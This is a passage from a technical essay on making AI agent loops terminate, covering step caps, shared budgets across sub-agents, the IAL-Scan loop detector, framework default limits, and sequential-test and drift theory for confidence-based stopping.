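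If sub-agents can start further sub-agents to any depth, a step cap on each agent does not bound the total number of steps. Each agent could use its first step to delegate the task to a new copy of itself, and the chain would grow forever while every agent's step counter stayed at 1.

One remedy is a single counter that all the agents share. *Running agents* explains that when one agent hands the conversation to another, OpenAI's SDK switches to the new agent and continues the same loop, which has one limit on turns.

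Retries can also defeat a cap if the harness adds one to its counter $k$ only after a tool call succeeds. A tool that fails every time then leaves $k$ unchanged, and the run never ends. The harness has to increment $k$ before each attempt.

### Finding loops that no cap covers

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find unbounded loops in agent repositories. They define an *infinite agentic loop* (IAL) as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path is a route through the program by which the result of one call leads to another call. A loop can qualify even if it eventually stops in practice, provided that only the model, a tool or some other outside condition can end it.

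IAL-Scan reads a project's Python code without running it, in five stages:

1. It collects the relevant facts from the code, such as loops, model calls, tool calls, growing message histories, exits and limits. It has models of eight agent frameworks, so it can tell, for example, that registering a tool in one file allows the framework to call it from another.
2. It arranges these facts in an *agentic loop dependence graph*. The nodes include loops, costly calls and state that grows. The edges show how execution can pass between them, for instance through a tool call, a retry or a hand-off to another agent.
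3. It finds the graph's *strongly connected components*, groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other. Execution can circulate indefinitely in such a group unless something stops it. IAL-Scan ignores exits and limits at this stage.
4. For each cycle, it works out what controls continuation and whether a bound covers the whole cycle.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews what is left and discards the cycles it considers bounded or harmless.

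The fourth stage checks whether real code meets the counter proof's assumptions. A framework's default cap counts as a bound, however large it is, but an exit that depends on the model's output does not. A turn limit on an inner agent also doesn't count if an outer loop can keep calling that agent.

One confirmed loop comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a sample application. One of its functions calls the model, with its tools available, inside a `while True` loop that ends only when the reply contains text or a tool call. If the reply is empty, the function adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model kept returning empty replies, the loop would run indefinitely and the conversation would grow with each round. A step cap on the surrounding agent would not help, because all of these calls happen within one step.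 Limiting the function to three attempts would fix the problem.

IAL-Scan produced 74 reports. Hou and colleagues checked them by hand, which left the 68 confirmed loops mentioned earlier:

| Failure pattern | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
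| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

In all six false reports, the feedback path was real, but IAL-Scan had missed a bound on it, such as a default limit of three iterations in the framework.

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the 6,549 scanned, but the true share could be much higher. To look for missed loops, Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with two methods based on general-purpose language models and found seven more. They made this comparison only in the 264 projects where the first four stages had already found a suspicious cycle, and did not search the other 6,285 for missed loops.

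They also removed parts of IAL-Scan one at a time and reran it on those 264 projects:

| Version | Cycles before the model's review | Reports | Confirmed loops found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Without framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the requirement that a cycle involve agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the bound check | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
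| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the language model's review | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework models and the language model's review clearly prevent many false reports, but the evidence that the bound check does is much weaker. Hou and colleagues ran the complete version three times, and it found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops because the language model's decisions varied. The third run gave 70 reports, 60 of them correct, the same figures as the version without the bound check. The language model also looks for limits, so it may duplicate much of that check.

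IAL-Scan deliberately excludes loops whose lack of progress is not visible in the code. For example, it should report the loop of the agent with the broken search index if that loop has no cap. Once the developer adds a cap of 20, the loop passes, even though all 20 searches may return irrelevant paragraphs.

### Checking configuration files

Developers often define part of an agent in a configuration file that lists its model, instructions, tools and step limit. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, gives these files a precise meaning by translating them into a *lambda calculus*, a minimal programming language in which every program is a function. In this language, the ReAct loop becomes an operator written $\mathrm{fix}_n$ with two rules:

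$$\mathrm{fix}_0\; e\; v \to v, \qquad \mathrm{fix}_n\; e\; v \to e\,(\mathrm{fix}_{n-1}\, e)\; v \quad \text{for } n > 0.$$

In this expression, $e$ is the body of the loop and $v$ is the agent's current state. The body receives $\mathrm{fix}_{n-1}\, e$ as a function it can call to repeat the loop. Each call reduces $n$ by one, and when $n$ reaches zero the loop returns its current state. The step limit is part of the program's grammar, so a developer cannot write a loop without one.

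Liu's proof of the $n$-round limit assumes that every call returns and that the body calls itself at most once per round, but the language's type rules do not enforce the second assumption. An agent could split a task in two and call itself on each half in turn. It would still stop, but it could take up to $2^n - 1$ rounds, over a million for a limit of 20. An ordinary ReAct loop calls itself only once per round, so the bound of $n$ is correct in that case.

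A second theorem bounds the cost of a run at $n$ times the cost of its most expensive call. In Liu's example, 20 steps at \$0.01 per call cost at most \$0.20. This assumes one call per step, but a ReAct step normally includes a model call and a tool call. Liu allowed for two calls per step when testing the bound on real runs. The \$0.01 must also be the price of the most expensive call, which is usually the last one if the agent re-sends a growing history.

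Liu turned the theory into a program that checks configuration files for mistakes. One rule looks for a tool that lets the model end the run. Without one, every action leads back into the loop. Of 835 configurations collected from GitHub, 483 listed no such tool:

| What else could end the run | Configurations |
|---|---|
| The framework's own code | 300 |
| Only a step cap or similar limit | 95 |
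| Nothing the checker could find | 88 |

As written, the 95 agents in the second row can stop only by hitting their cap. This guarantees that they terminate, but they can't stop early when the task is done.

Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 are false alarms. A hand check covered 50 errors from the full set of rules, all from frameworks other than CrewAI, which routinely defines its tools in Python. Of these, 23 were false alarms because the agent's Python code or environment settings supplied what the checker had reported missing. When the checker also read the Python code, it wrongly flagged only one of the 50.

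### Budgets for tokens, time and money

A step cap controls cost only loosely because later steps cost more than earlier ones. Most harnesses send the model the whole history at every step. If each step adds $a$ tokens, then $n$ steps process

$$a + 2a + \cdots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With $a = 1{,}500$, a run of 20 steps processes 315,000 tokens and a run of 100 steps about 7.6 million. Five times as many steps cost 24 times as much.

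A growing history also limits the run by accident. The room left in the model's context window is a ranking function as long as every step adds at least one token and the harness stops when the window is full. At 1,500 tokens per step, a window of one million tokens fills after 666 steps, by which time the run has processed about 333 million tokens in total. Harnesses for long tasks often remove this bound by trimming the history. *Loop Control*, the official guide to loops in Vercel's AI SDK, includes code that discards old messages once the history passes 100,000 tokens.

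The same guide includes an example that stops a run based on estimated cost. It prices the tokens used so far at \$0.01 per thousand for input and \$0.03 per thousand for output, and ends the run once the total exceeds \$0.50. If each step adds 1,500 tokens to the input, the input alone has cost \$0.42 after seven steps and \$0.54 after eight, so the run stops at least four cents over budget.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) explains why overshooting a token budget is hard to avoid. A harness receives a model call's token count only when the call finishes, so it can refuse the next call but cannot stop the current one in time. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness halted it. If every call has a maximum size, total use stays below the budget plus that maximum.

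Ye and Tan designed their system for cases like one from late 2025, when two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team found out when it received a bill for \$47,000. The research system had no stopping conditions, spending limit or live cost monitoring.

An *agent contract* specifies the task's inputs and outputs, the tools the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a time limit, criteria for success and the conditions that end the run. The resources can include tokens, model calls, web searches and money. The harness checks usage after every action and stops the agent when any budget runs out.

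A set of budgets guarantees termination only if every step uses at least some fixed amount of a limited resource. A limit of six web searches does not bound an agent that can keep reading files. A time limit covers every kind of step, but Ye and Tan check the clock before each action, so a tool that hangs needs its own timeout.

Contracts also prevent delegated budgets from multiplying. For each resource, the amounts used by all the agents together must not exceed the total budget $B$:

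$$\sum_j c_j \le B.$$

The steps an agent gives its sub-agents must come out of its own budget. If it has 20 steps left and gives a sub-agent eight, it keeps 12, and any steps the sub-agent doesn't use can be returned to the budget. The whole group can then take at most 20 steps, whereas 20 sub-agents with separate caps of 20 could take 400. The rule also prevents endless delegation, as long as starting a sub-agent uses at least one step.

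The harness can also tell the model how much budget remains, which may encourage it to finish early. Ye and Tan treat this as a soft limit, citing earlier work in which models often exceeded a token budget stated in their instructions, especially a tight one. A termination proof can rely only on the limit that the harness enforces.

In the main test, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair had at most three rounds, a 50,000-token budget and regular updates on their usage. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 and made it far more predictable. The pair solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss.

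The lower cap on rounds explains only part of the saving. The average number of model calls fell by half, from 9.0 to 4.5, while tokens fell by 90%, so calls also became much shorter. The budget messages may have shortened them. Because both versions had a cap, the experiment does not compare a bounded loop with an unbounded one.

An operator can also set a limit outside the harness, where it covers every loop in the organisation. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a monthly spending cap. Once the cap is reached, OpenAI's servers refuse the affected requests with error code 429. This limits spending but does not end the loop. Software often responds to a 429 error by waiting and trying again, because the same code also signals a temporary rate limit. A harness that retries without a limit could keep retrying until the next month and then start spending again.

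### Default caps in common frameworks

Many developers keep whatever cap their framework provides. The defaults range from a single step to no limit:

| Framework | Default limit | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 10,007 super-steps | Documentation, 24 November 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, JavaScript edition | 10 turns | Release notes for version 0.10.0 |
| Vercel AI SDK, `ToolLoopAgent` | 20 steps | Documentation, 29 October 2026 |
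| Vercel AI SDK, `WorkflowAgent` | None | Documentation, 29 October 2026 |
| Vercel AI SDK, `generateText` and `streamText` | 1 step | Documentation, 29 October 2026 |

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are functions. It runs one node, or several in parallel, in each *super-step*. An agent with one node for the model and another for its tools needs two super-steps per pass through the loop. The default super-step limit therefore allows about 5,000 passes, which take about 14 hours at ten seconds each. Passes through a loop inside a node, like the one in NVIDIA's assistant, do not count as super-steps.

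According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the official guide to LangGraph, the default limit has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4 and was 10,000 for several versions before that. Another official page, *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, lists the default as 25. A third, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, as of 1 July 2026, advises developers whose graphs reach the limit to pass in a higher one and uses 1,000 as its example. Setting the limit to 1,000 would lower it by 90% from the current default.

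Developers can also switch some of these caps off. In OpenAI's SDK, they can set the maximum number of turns to `null` in JavaScript or `None` in Python. In Vercel's AI SDK, the setting `isLoopFinished()` removes the limit of 20 and, despite its name, is documented as never triggering. After any of these changes, the model alone decides when a normal run ends.

### What a cap leaves open

A cap guarantees nothing about the answer. If an agent reaches its cap after 20 useless searches, the harness has to return an error, a fixed message or the model's best guess. LangGraph raises an error by default. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer called nirgi asked how to stop an agent before this happens, because the error seemed to discard everything the agent had produced. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes how a graph can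 track its remaining steps and return its results before reaching the limit. OpenAI's SDK also raises an error, but a developer can replace it with a message such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit."

A best guess is riskier because it looks the same as a normal answer. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) recommends that every run end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and that running out of budget never count as success. Macedo found that 74% of the loops in a public collection of 50 for coding agents named their end states.

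The same cap also has to suit easy and hard tasks. Narrative's *Max iterations exceeded*, a help page for a commercial agent service, gives three rounds as a sensible default for trivial prompts but notes that research tasks often need 8 to 15. A cap of three would cut those tasks off. If each step adds 1,500 tokens and the agent rereads its whole context every time, an agent with a broken index would process 180,000 tokens under a cap of 15, compared with 9,000 under a cap of three. An agent that knows its cap may also delay its answer until the last permitted step. A later section covers experiments on this.

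Tight limits can also reduce the number of correct answers. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under different time limits. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. The experiment changed both the time limit and the amount of reasoning, so their separate effects are unknown.

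Some harnesses choose a different cap for each task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a tool that calculates the cap from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time available, so a research task can get more steps than a simple lookup. But the tool sets the cap before the first search, so the cap is the same whether the index is working or broken.

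## Evidence accumulating towards a confidence threshold

A developer can have the agent stop when it is confident enough in its answer, for example 95% sure, instead of fixing the number of steps in advance. Statisticians have studied rules of this kind since the 1940s. Their theorems show when such a rule ends a run and when it lets the run go on forever.

### Adding up evidence

Suppose a user asks whether Jørn Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 2003, and let $H$ be the hypothesis that he did. The *log-odds* of $H$ are

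$$\ell = \ln\frac{P(H)}{1-P(H)}.$$

A belief of 50% has log-odds of 0. A belief of 95% has log-odds of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, and a belief of 5% has $-2.94$. By Bayes' rule, a tool result $r$ changes the log-odds by

$$\lambda(r) = \ln\frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

If a search returns a supporting page 62.2% of the time when $H$ is true and 37.8% of the time when it is false, each supporting page adds about 0.5 to the log-odds of $H$, and each opposing page subtracts the same amount. The agent can add up these scores when the results are independent given whether $H$ is true.

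Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies this sum to language-model agents. A small model tracks the log-odds that its answer will be right, and hands the task to a larger model when they fall too low. The evidence comes from signals such as how uncertain the small model is about each word it writes.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the theory of such rules during the Second World War, in a Columbia University group that advised the US Department of Defense. A preliminary version appeared in a restricted report in 1943, according to *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985* (Lai, 2009). Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

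Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* decides between two hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$. After $n$ results it computes the likelihood ratio

$$L_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_i \mid H_1)}{P(r_i \mid H_0)}.$$

The tester picks two thresholds, $A < 1 < B$, and collects results while $L_n$ lies between them. The tester accepts $H_1$ if $L_n$ reaches $B$ and $H_0$ if $L_n$ falls to $A$.

The thresholds control the error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of accepting $H_1$ when $H_0$ is true, and $\beta$ the chance of the opposite mistake. Every sequence of results that ends at $B$ or above is at least $B$ times as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. Adding up all such sequences gives $1-\beta \ge B\alpha$, and the same argument at the lower threshold gives $\beta \le A(1-\alpha)$. If $L_n$ always lands exactly on a threshold, both become equalities, so

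$$B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

For error rates of 5% each, $B = 19$ and $A = 1/19$, or $\pm 2.94$ on the log scale. An agent that starts from even odds and answers once it is 95% confident in either hypothesis is therefore running Wald's test.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer results on average. With the search tool described above, this test takes about 22 results on average and is wrong 4.7% of the time. An agent that fixed the number of results in advance and chose the majority answer would need about 45 to match that error rate.

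### What uninformative results do to a sound reasoner

An uninformative result is equally likely whether $H$ is true or false, so its score is $\ln 1 = 0$. Suppose the agent vaguely remembers Utzon's prize and starts 60% sure, with log-odds of 0.41. The paragraphs about the lighthouse, the snail and the football club leave the log-odds at 0.41, as does every later paragraph from the broken index, so the agent never reaches the threshold of 2.94 and never stops.

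Even slightly informative results eventually end the run. Lai describes a theorem, published by Joseph Doob in 1953, that if $H_0$ is true and the results are independent draws from one distribution, $L_n$ tends to zero with probability one, so it must cross the lower threshold. The only exception is when both hypotheses give every result the same probability, in which case $L_n$ stays at 1.

The agent can still stop if it also tracks the probability that the index is broken. Suppose a working index returns an irrelevant paragraph for 30% of queries and a broken one does so for every query. Each irrelevant paragraph then adds $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ to the log-odds that the index is broken. If the agent starts with a probability of 1%, seven irrelevant paragraphs in a row raise it above 95%, and the agent can then give up.

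### An agent that reads noise as evidence

Few agents are perfectly sound, so consider one that treats every result as evidence. It counts any paragraph that mentions 2003 as support, worth $+0.5$, and any other paragraph as opposition, worth $-0.5$. Starting from even odds, it needs six more favourable results than unfavourable ones to pass 2.94, since a lead of five gives only 2.5. Let $S_n$ be the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones after $n$ calls. $S_n$ is a *random walk*, a quantity that moves by independent random steps.

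The length of the run depends on the share of favourable results and on whether the agent also has a lower threshold at which it answers "no".

| Favourable results | Thresholds | Chance of ever stopping | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Upper only | 1 | 15 |
| 50% | Upper and lower | 1 | 36 |
| 50% | Upper only | 1 | infinite |
| 40% | Upper and lower | 1 | 25 |
| 40% | Upper only | 8.8% | infinite |

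**Mostly favourable results.** The figure of 15 comes from *Wald's identity*. If each result adds evidence $Y_i$ with average $\mu$, then

$$E[Y_1 + \cdots + Y_T] = \mu\, E[T].$$

The average total evidence equals the average evidence per step times the average number of steps. Step $i$ contributes only if the run is still going, which depends on earlier results and not on $Y_i$. Its average contribution is therefore $\mu\,P(T \ge i)$, and these probabilities add up to $E[T]$. If 70% of results are favourable, $S_n$ rises by $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ per call on average. The run ends with $S_n$ at exactly 6, so it takes $6/0.4 = 15$ calls on average.

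According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Wald identity*, the identity holds when the average step size and the average number of steps are both finite and the decision to stop does not use future results. We can check that the average number of steps is finite here by capping the run at $n$ calls. A capped run ends with accumulated evidence of 6 or below, so its average length is at most 15 calls for every $n$, and the uncapped average is therefore also at most 15.

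**Fair noise with two thresholds.** When favourable and unfavourable results are equally common, $\mu = 0$ and Wald's identity can't give the average run length, but we can find it from the square of $S_n$. From any position $s$, the next square is $(s+1)^2$ or $(s-1)^2$. These average $s^2 + 1$, so the square grows by one per call on average. The run ends when the square reaches 36, which takes 36 calls on average. The walk is equally likely to end at either threshold, whatever the truth about Utzon, so the agent reports 95% confidence but is wrong half the time.

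Very long runs are rare in this case. From any point between the thresholds, six consecutive results towards the nearer threshold are enough to reach it, and the chance of that is at least $1/64$. The chance of a run lasting more than $6m$ calls is therefore at most $(63/64)^m$. The true chances are much lower. About 4% of runs last more than 100 calls, and about one in a million last more than 400.

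Charles Stein proved the general result in *A Note on Cumulative Sums* (1946). With a threshold on each side and independent, identically distributed scores, the chance of a long run shrinks exponentially unless every score is zero. A similar argument proves it. If some scores are not zero, then for some $\delta > 0$, each score has probability $p > 0$ of exceeding $\delta$ in one particular direction. If the thresholds are $w$ apart, a streak of $m \ge w/\delta$ such scores moves the log-odds past a threshold from any point between them. So each block of $m$ calls ends the run with probability at least $p^m$.

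Stein's exception is the sound reasoner with the broken index. Agents close to that exception stop with probability one but can take an extremely long time. With fair noise and two thresholds, the average number of calls is the square of the number of net results needed:

| Score per result | Net results needed | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| $\pm 1$ | 3 | 9 |
| $\pm 0.5$ | 6 | 36 |
| $\pm 0.1$ | 30 | 900 |
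| $\pm 0.01$ | 295 | 87,025 |

The less an agent reads into noise, the longer it runs.

Scores that change over time can also prevent stopping. Perng (1977), in *Some Extensions of a Theorem of Stein on Cumulative Sums*, finds conditions under which long runs remain exponentially rare when each result has its own weight. Some condition on the weights is necessary because, if an agent loses trust in the index and halves the weight each time, its scores are $\pm 0.5$, $\pm 0.25$, $\pm 0.125$ and so on. Their total never exceeds 1, so an agent that starts from even odds never reaches the threshold of 2.94.

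Suppose that the noise is fair and the agent may answer "yes" at 95% confidence but must otherwise keep searching. Like the walker trying to reach home in the first section, the agent stops with probability one, but its average number of calls is infinite. If the average were finite, Wald's identity would make the average of $S_T$ equal to $0 \times E[T] = 0$, but $S_T$ is always 6. About 45% of runs are still going after 100 calls, 15% after 1,000 and 4.8% after 10,000. The agent answers "yes" in every run that ends, even if the right answer is "no".

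**Mostly unfavourable results.** With 40% favourable results, the walk drifts away from the upper threshold. To find the chance that it ever gets there, consider the quantity $M_n = 1.5^{S_n}$. A favourable result multiplies it by 1.5 and an unfavourable one divides it by 1.5, so the average factor per call is

$$0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{1.5} = 1.$$

$M_n$ starts at 1, and its average stays at 1. In runs that stop, it ends at $1.5^6 \approx 11.4$. In runs that never stop, $S_n$ falls without limit and $M_n$ tends to zero. The chance of stopping is therefore $1/11.4 \approx 8.8\%$, and about 91% of runs never end. The runs that end take 30 calls on average, so someone who saw only a log of completed runs would wrongly conclude that the agent reliably stops.

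This calculation is a special case of a second identity, which Wald published in 1944. That identity uses the exponential of the sum to find the chance of reaching a threshold, while the identity for averages gives the time needed to reach it.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that had to guess a hidden digit from noisy readings. It counted the readings for each digit, turned the counts into preferences with a softmax, and guessed when one preference crossed a threshold. It earned 30 points for a correct first guess, lost one point for each further reading, and lost 30 for a wrong guess or for not guessing within 30 steps. When 60% of readings were wrong, an agent that learned its threshold averaged 17.4 points, while a standard recurrent network that could choose to wait at each step averaged $-23$.

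In the noisiest setting that Agarwal and colleagues tried, 80% of readings were wrong. At 90%, all ten digits would be equally likely and the readings would carry no information. The counts would still drift apart by chance. Without the 30-step limit, one digit would eventually get far enough ahead to trigger a guess, and the agent would mistake noise for evidence, as the one that looks for "2003" does.

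### Tests designed to run forever

Never stopping can be the right behaviour. An inspector who samples goods from a production line wants an alarm if quality drops, and otherwise wants to keep sampling. In the 1960s Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins designed tests for such purposes. A *test of power one* stops only to reject the hypothesis $H_0$ that there is nothing to find, and it satisfies

$$P_0(T < \infty) \le \alpha, \qquad P_1(T < \infty) = 1.$$

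The test stops with probability one if there is something to find, but runs forever with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if there is nothing ($H_0$). *A Best Sequential Test for Symmetry* (Burdick, 1973) uses the name "test of Robbins type" for any test that might never stop when $H_0$ is true.

The agent with only an upper threshold is running such a test. Let $H_0$ be that 40% of results are favourable and $H_1$ that 60% are. When $H_1$ is true, the agent always stops, after 30 calls on average. When $H_0$ is true, it stops in 8.8% of runs. So an agent allowed to report success but not failure has, in effect, a design that statisticians chose because it usually doesn't stop when there is nothing to find.

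No test with the same false-alarm rate can be faster here. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, gives the lower bound

$$E_1[T] \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_r P_1(r)\ln\frac{P_1(r)}{P_0(r)}.$$

Here $D$ is the average evidence per result when $H_1$ is true, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The bound follows from Wald's identity, because the average total evidence must be at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and each call adds $D$ on average. For 60% against 40%, $D$ is about 0.081 and the bound is 30 calls, which the agent achieves exactly. For 51% against 49%, $D$ falls to 0.0008 and the bound rises to about 3,040 calls. As results become less informative, even the best test of this kind needs more calls to find something that is really there.

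A fixed threshold on the net count doesn't give a test of power one if $H_0$ includes fair noise, because a fair walk reaches every fixed level. Darling and Robbins therefore made the threshold rise as results come in. The threshold has to stay above nearly all fair walks, whose highest peaks grow like $\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}$. It also has to grow more slowly than $n$, so that a walk with any steady upward drift eventually crosses it. After 10,000 results, the formula for the peaks gives about 211, while a walk with 51% favourable results has reached 200 on average. After 20,000 results, the figures are about 303 and 400. *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (Robbins, 1970) presents the theory behind these thresholds.

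If the threshold rises, an agent that treats fair noise as evidence rarely gives a false "yes", but otherwise it runs forever. Lai notes that limits on time and resources make open-ended tests infeasible. An agent that uses such a test needs a step cap, or a penalty per call that eventually makes giving up worthwhile.

### Limits on false confidence

A *calibrated* agent is right 95% of the time when it is 95% sure, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Its belief has the *martingale property*, which means that the average of its next belief, given everything so far, equals its current belief. The proof takes one line. If $P(r)$ is the probability the agent gives to the result $r$, then

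$$\sum_r P(r)\,P(H \mid r) = \sum_r P(H \text{ and } r) = P(H).$$

With the search tool that adds or subtracts 0.5, for example, an agent at 50% moves to 62.2% or 37.8% with equal probability, and these average 50%. The agent can expect to learn something, but not to become more confident in a particular answer. Shaikh proves the same property for the small model's belief in its own success, but warns against concluding that waiting is worthless. Another result can lead to a better decision even if it doesn't raise the average belief.

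The martingale property limits how often the agent becomes confident in something false. Suppose $H$ is false, and let $L_n$ be the likelihood ratio in favour of $H$. The next result multiplies $L_n$ by an average of

$$\sum_r P(r \mid \text{not } H)\,\frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \text{not } H)} = \sum_r P(r \mid H) = 1,$$

assuming that any result possible under one hypothesis is possible under the other. So $L_n$ averages 1 at every step. If the agent freezes $L_n$ once it reaches $B$, the average is still 1. The frozen runs alone contribute at least $B$ times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most $1/B$:

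$$P(L_n \ge B \text{ for some } n \mid H \text{ is false}) \le \frac{1}{B}.$$

This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. It holds however many calls the agent makes. Starting from even odds, 95% confidence requires $L_n \ge 19$, so the chance that a calibrated agent ever becomes 95% sure of a false answer is at most 5.3%. An agent that starts 60% sure needs less new evidence, so the bound rises to 7.9%.

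The limit is slightly higher than the true error rate because each result moves the total score by a fixed step. The agent with scores of $\pm 0.5$ passes 2.94 by landing on 3.0, so its true rate is $e^{-3} \approx 5.0\%$. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces it with an exact equation. A tester who knows the maximum number of results can use this equation to derive a lower threshold with the same error rate. With a cap of 18 calls, for instance, the agent can answer after five net favourable results instead of six, and it then accepts a false hypothesis in 4.9% of runs.

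The same reasoning also limits how often the agent stops. If a calibrated agent starts with belief $\pi$ in an answer, the probability that its belief ever reaches $b$ is at most $\pi/b$. An agent that starts 10% sure of an answer and may stop only when it is 95% sure of that answer will stop in at most about 10.5% of runs, no matter how good its tools are. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that may stop on any of several answers, because the bounds for all the answers add up to more than one.

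The agent that treats fair noise as evidence is not calibrated, so none of these limits apply to it. With only an upper threshold, it becomes 95% sure of a false answer in every run instead of in 5.3% of runs.

### Where language models depart from the model

The results an agent gets are rarely independent. If five websites carry the same press release, the first copy may justify adding 0.5 to the log-odds, but the other four justify adding almost nothing. An agent that scores each copy separately adds 2.5. As Lai points out for likelihood ratios in general, Ville's inequality still holds for dependent results if the agent scores each one by how surprising it is given all the earlier ones. However, the formulas for the average number of calls no longer hold. A tool that alternates favourable and unfavourable results keeps the log-odds moving between 0 and 0.5 forever, even with both thresholds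 in place.

The martingale property still holds when a calibrated agent chooses its own queries, because no query can raise its belief on average. But the wording of a query can produce results that look like support. A search for "Utzon Pritzker 1998" on an engine that matches words is likely to return pages containing "1998", whether or not he won that year. A sound reasoner would expect those pages and give them little weight, while an agent that ignores the wording of its query would count them as evidence. An agent can also stop learning by repeating a query whose results it already knows. A later section discusses beliefs that trap an agent in this way.

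A language model has no explicit log-odds that it compares with a threshold. A developer can ask it for a probability, but that number doesn't necessarily control what the model does. In their experiment with failing sources, Zhang and colleagues asked models how likely they were to succeed if they answered now and if they continued. They asked this in a copy of the conversation that the models never saw again. When its report favoured answering now, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 11% of the time (267 of 2,443 decisions) and Llama-3.1-8B about 5% (32 of 595). These models are small, but the result shows that a model's stated belief can have little connection to its decision to stop.

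A harness can keep the log-odds itself and end the run when they cross a threshold. The theorems then apply to a number the program actually stores, but their conclusions about error depend on where the scores come from. Shaikh argues that developers must learn the scores from runs with known outcomes, because a model can be confidently wrong and its raw uncertainty is not a probability of failure. Shaikh's proofs treat the signals as independent given the outcome, an assumption the paper calls an idealisation. In a first test, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand its work to one with 7 billion. The learned belief distinguished successes from failures more accurately as the small model wrote more, which confirmed one of three predictions registered in advance. The test also confirmed a second prediction, that at equal cost, handing over partway through gives better results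 than waiting for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand over.

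## Hitting-time bounds when each call makes some progress

Many tasks have a measure of the work left, such as the number of failing tests or the number of documents still to find. If every call lowers that measure on average, an upper bound on the average length of the run is easy to calculate. Researchers have applied this idea to language-model agents in several ways, all of which depend on the calls making progress.

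### The additive drift theorem

Suppose a coding agent starts with 12 failing tests. Each edit fixes one test with probability 0.7, breaks a passing one with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing. The number of failing tests falls by $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$ per edit on average, so the agent needs at most $12/0.5 = 24$ edits on average to make every test pass.

In general, let $X_t \ge 0$ be the work left after $t$ steps, and let $T$ be the *hitting time*, the first step at which it reaches zero. Suppose that as long as any work remains, the next step lowers it by at least $d > 0$ on average, whatever has happened so far. Then

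$$E[T] \le \frac{X_0}{d}.$$

This is the *additive drift theorem*, and the average fall per step is the *drift*. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), He and Yao derived it in 2001 from a deeper result that Hajek published in 1982. They used it to bound the running time of evolutionary algorithms, which look for good solutions by making random changes and keeping the improvements. *Drift Analysis* (2017) notes that mathematicians have rediscovered the theorem many times under various names.

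*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short proof. Freeze the process once it reaches zero. A run is still going after $t$ steps with probability $P(T>t)$, and in those runs the next step removes at least $d$ on average. In all other runs nothing changes. So

$$d\,P(T>t) \le E[X_t] - E[X_{t+1}].$$

We add up these inequalities for $t = 0, 1, \ldots, n$. Neighbouring terms on the right cancel and leave $X_0 - E[X_{n+1}]$, which is at most $X_0$ because the work left is never negative. The probabilities on the left add up to $E[T]$ as $n$ grows, which gives the theorem.

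The measure must not go below zero, and *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift* (2018) shows that the theorem can fail if it does. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and at each step stays there with probability 0.99 or drops to $-99$ with probability 0.01. It falls by 1 per step on average, so the formula gives an average of one step, but the true average is 100.

The drift condition also has to hold in every state where work remains. Suppose the agent can easily fix 11 of its 12 tests, but the last one depends on documentation that its search tool never returns. Once only that test is failing, the drift is zero and the run never ends, even though nearly all of the agent's early edits helped.

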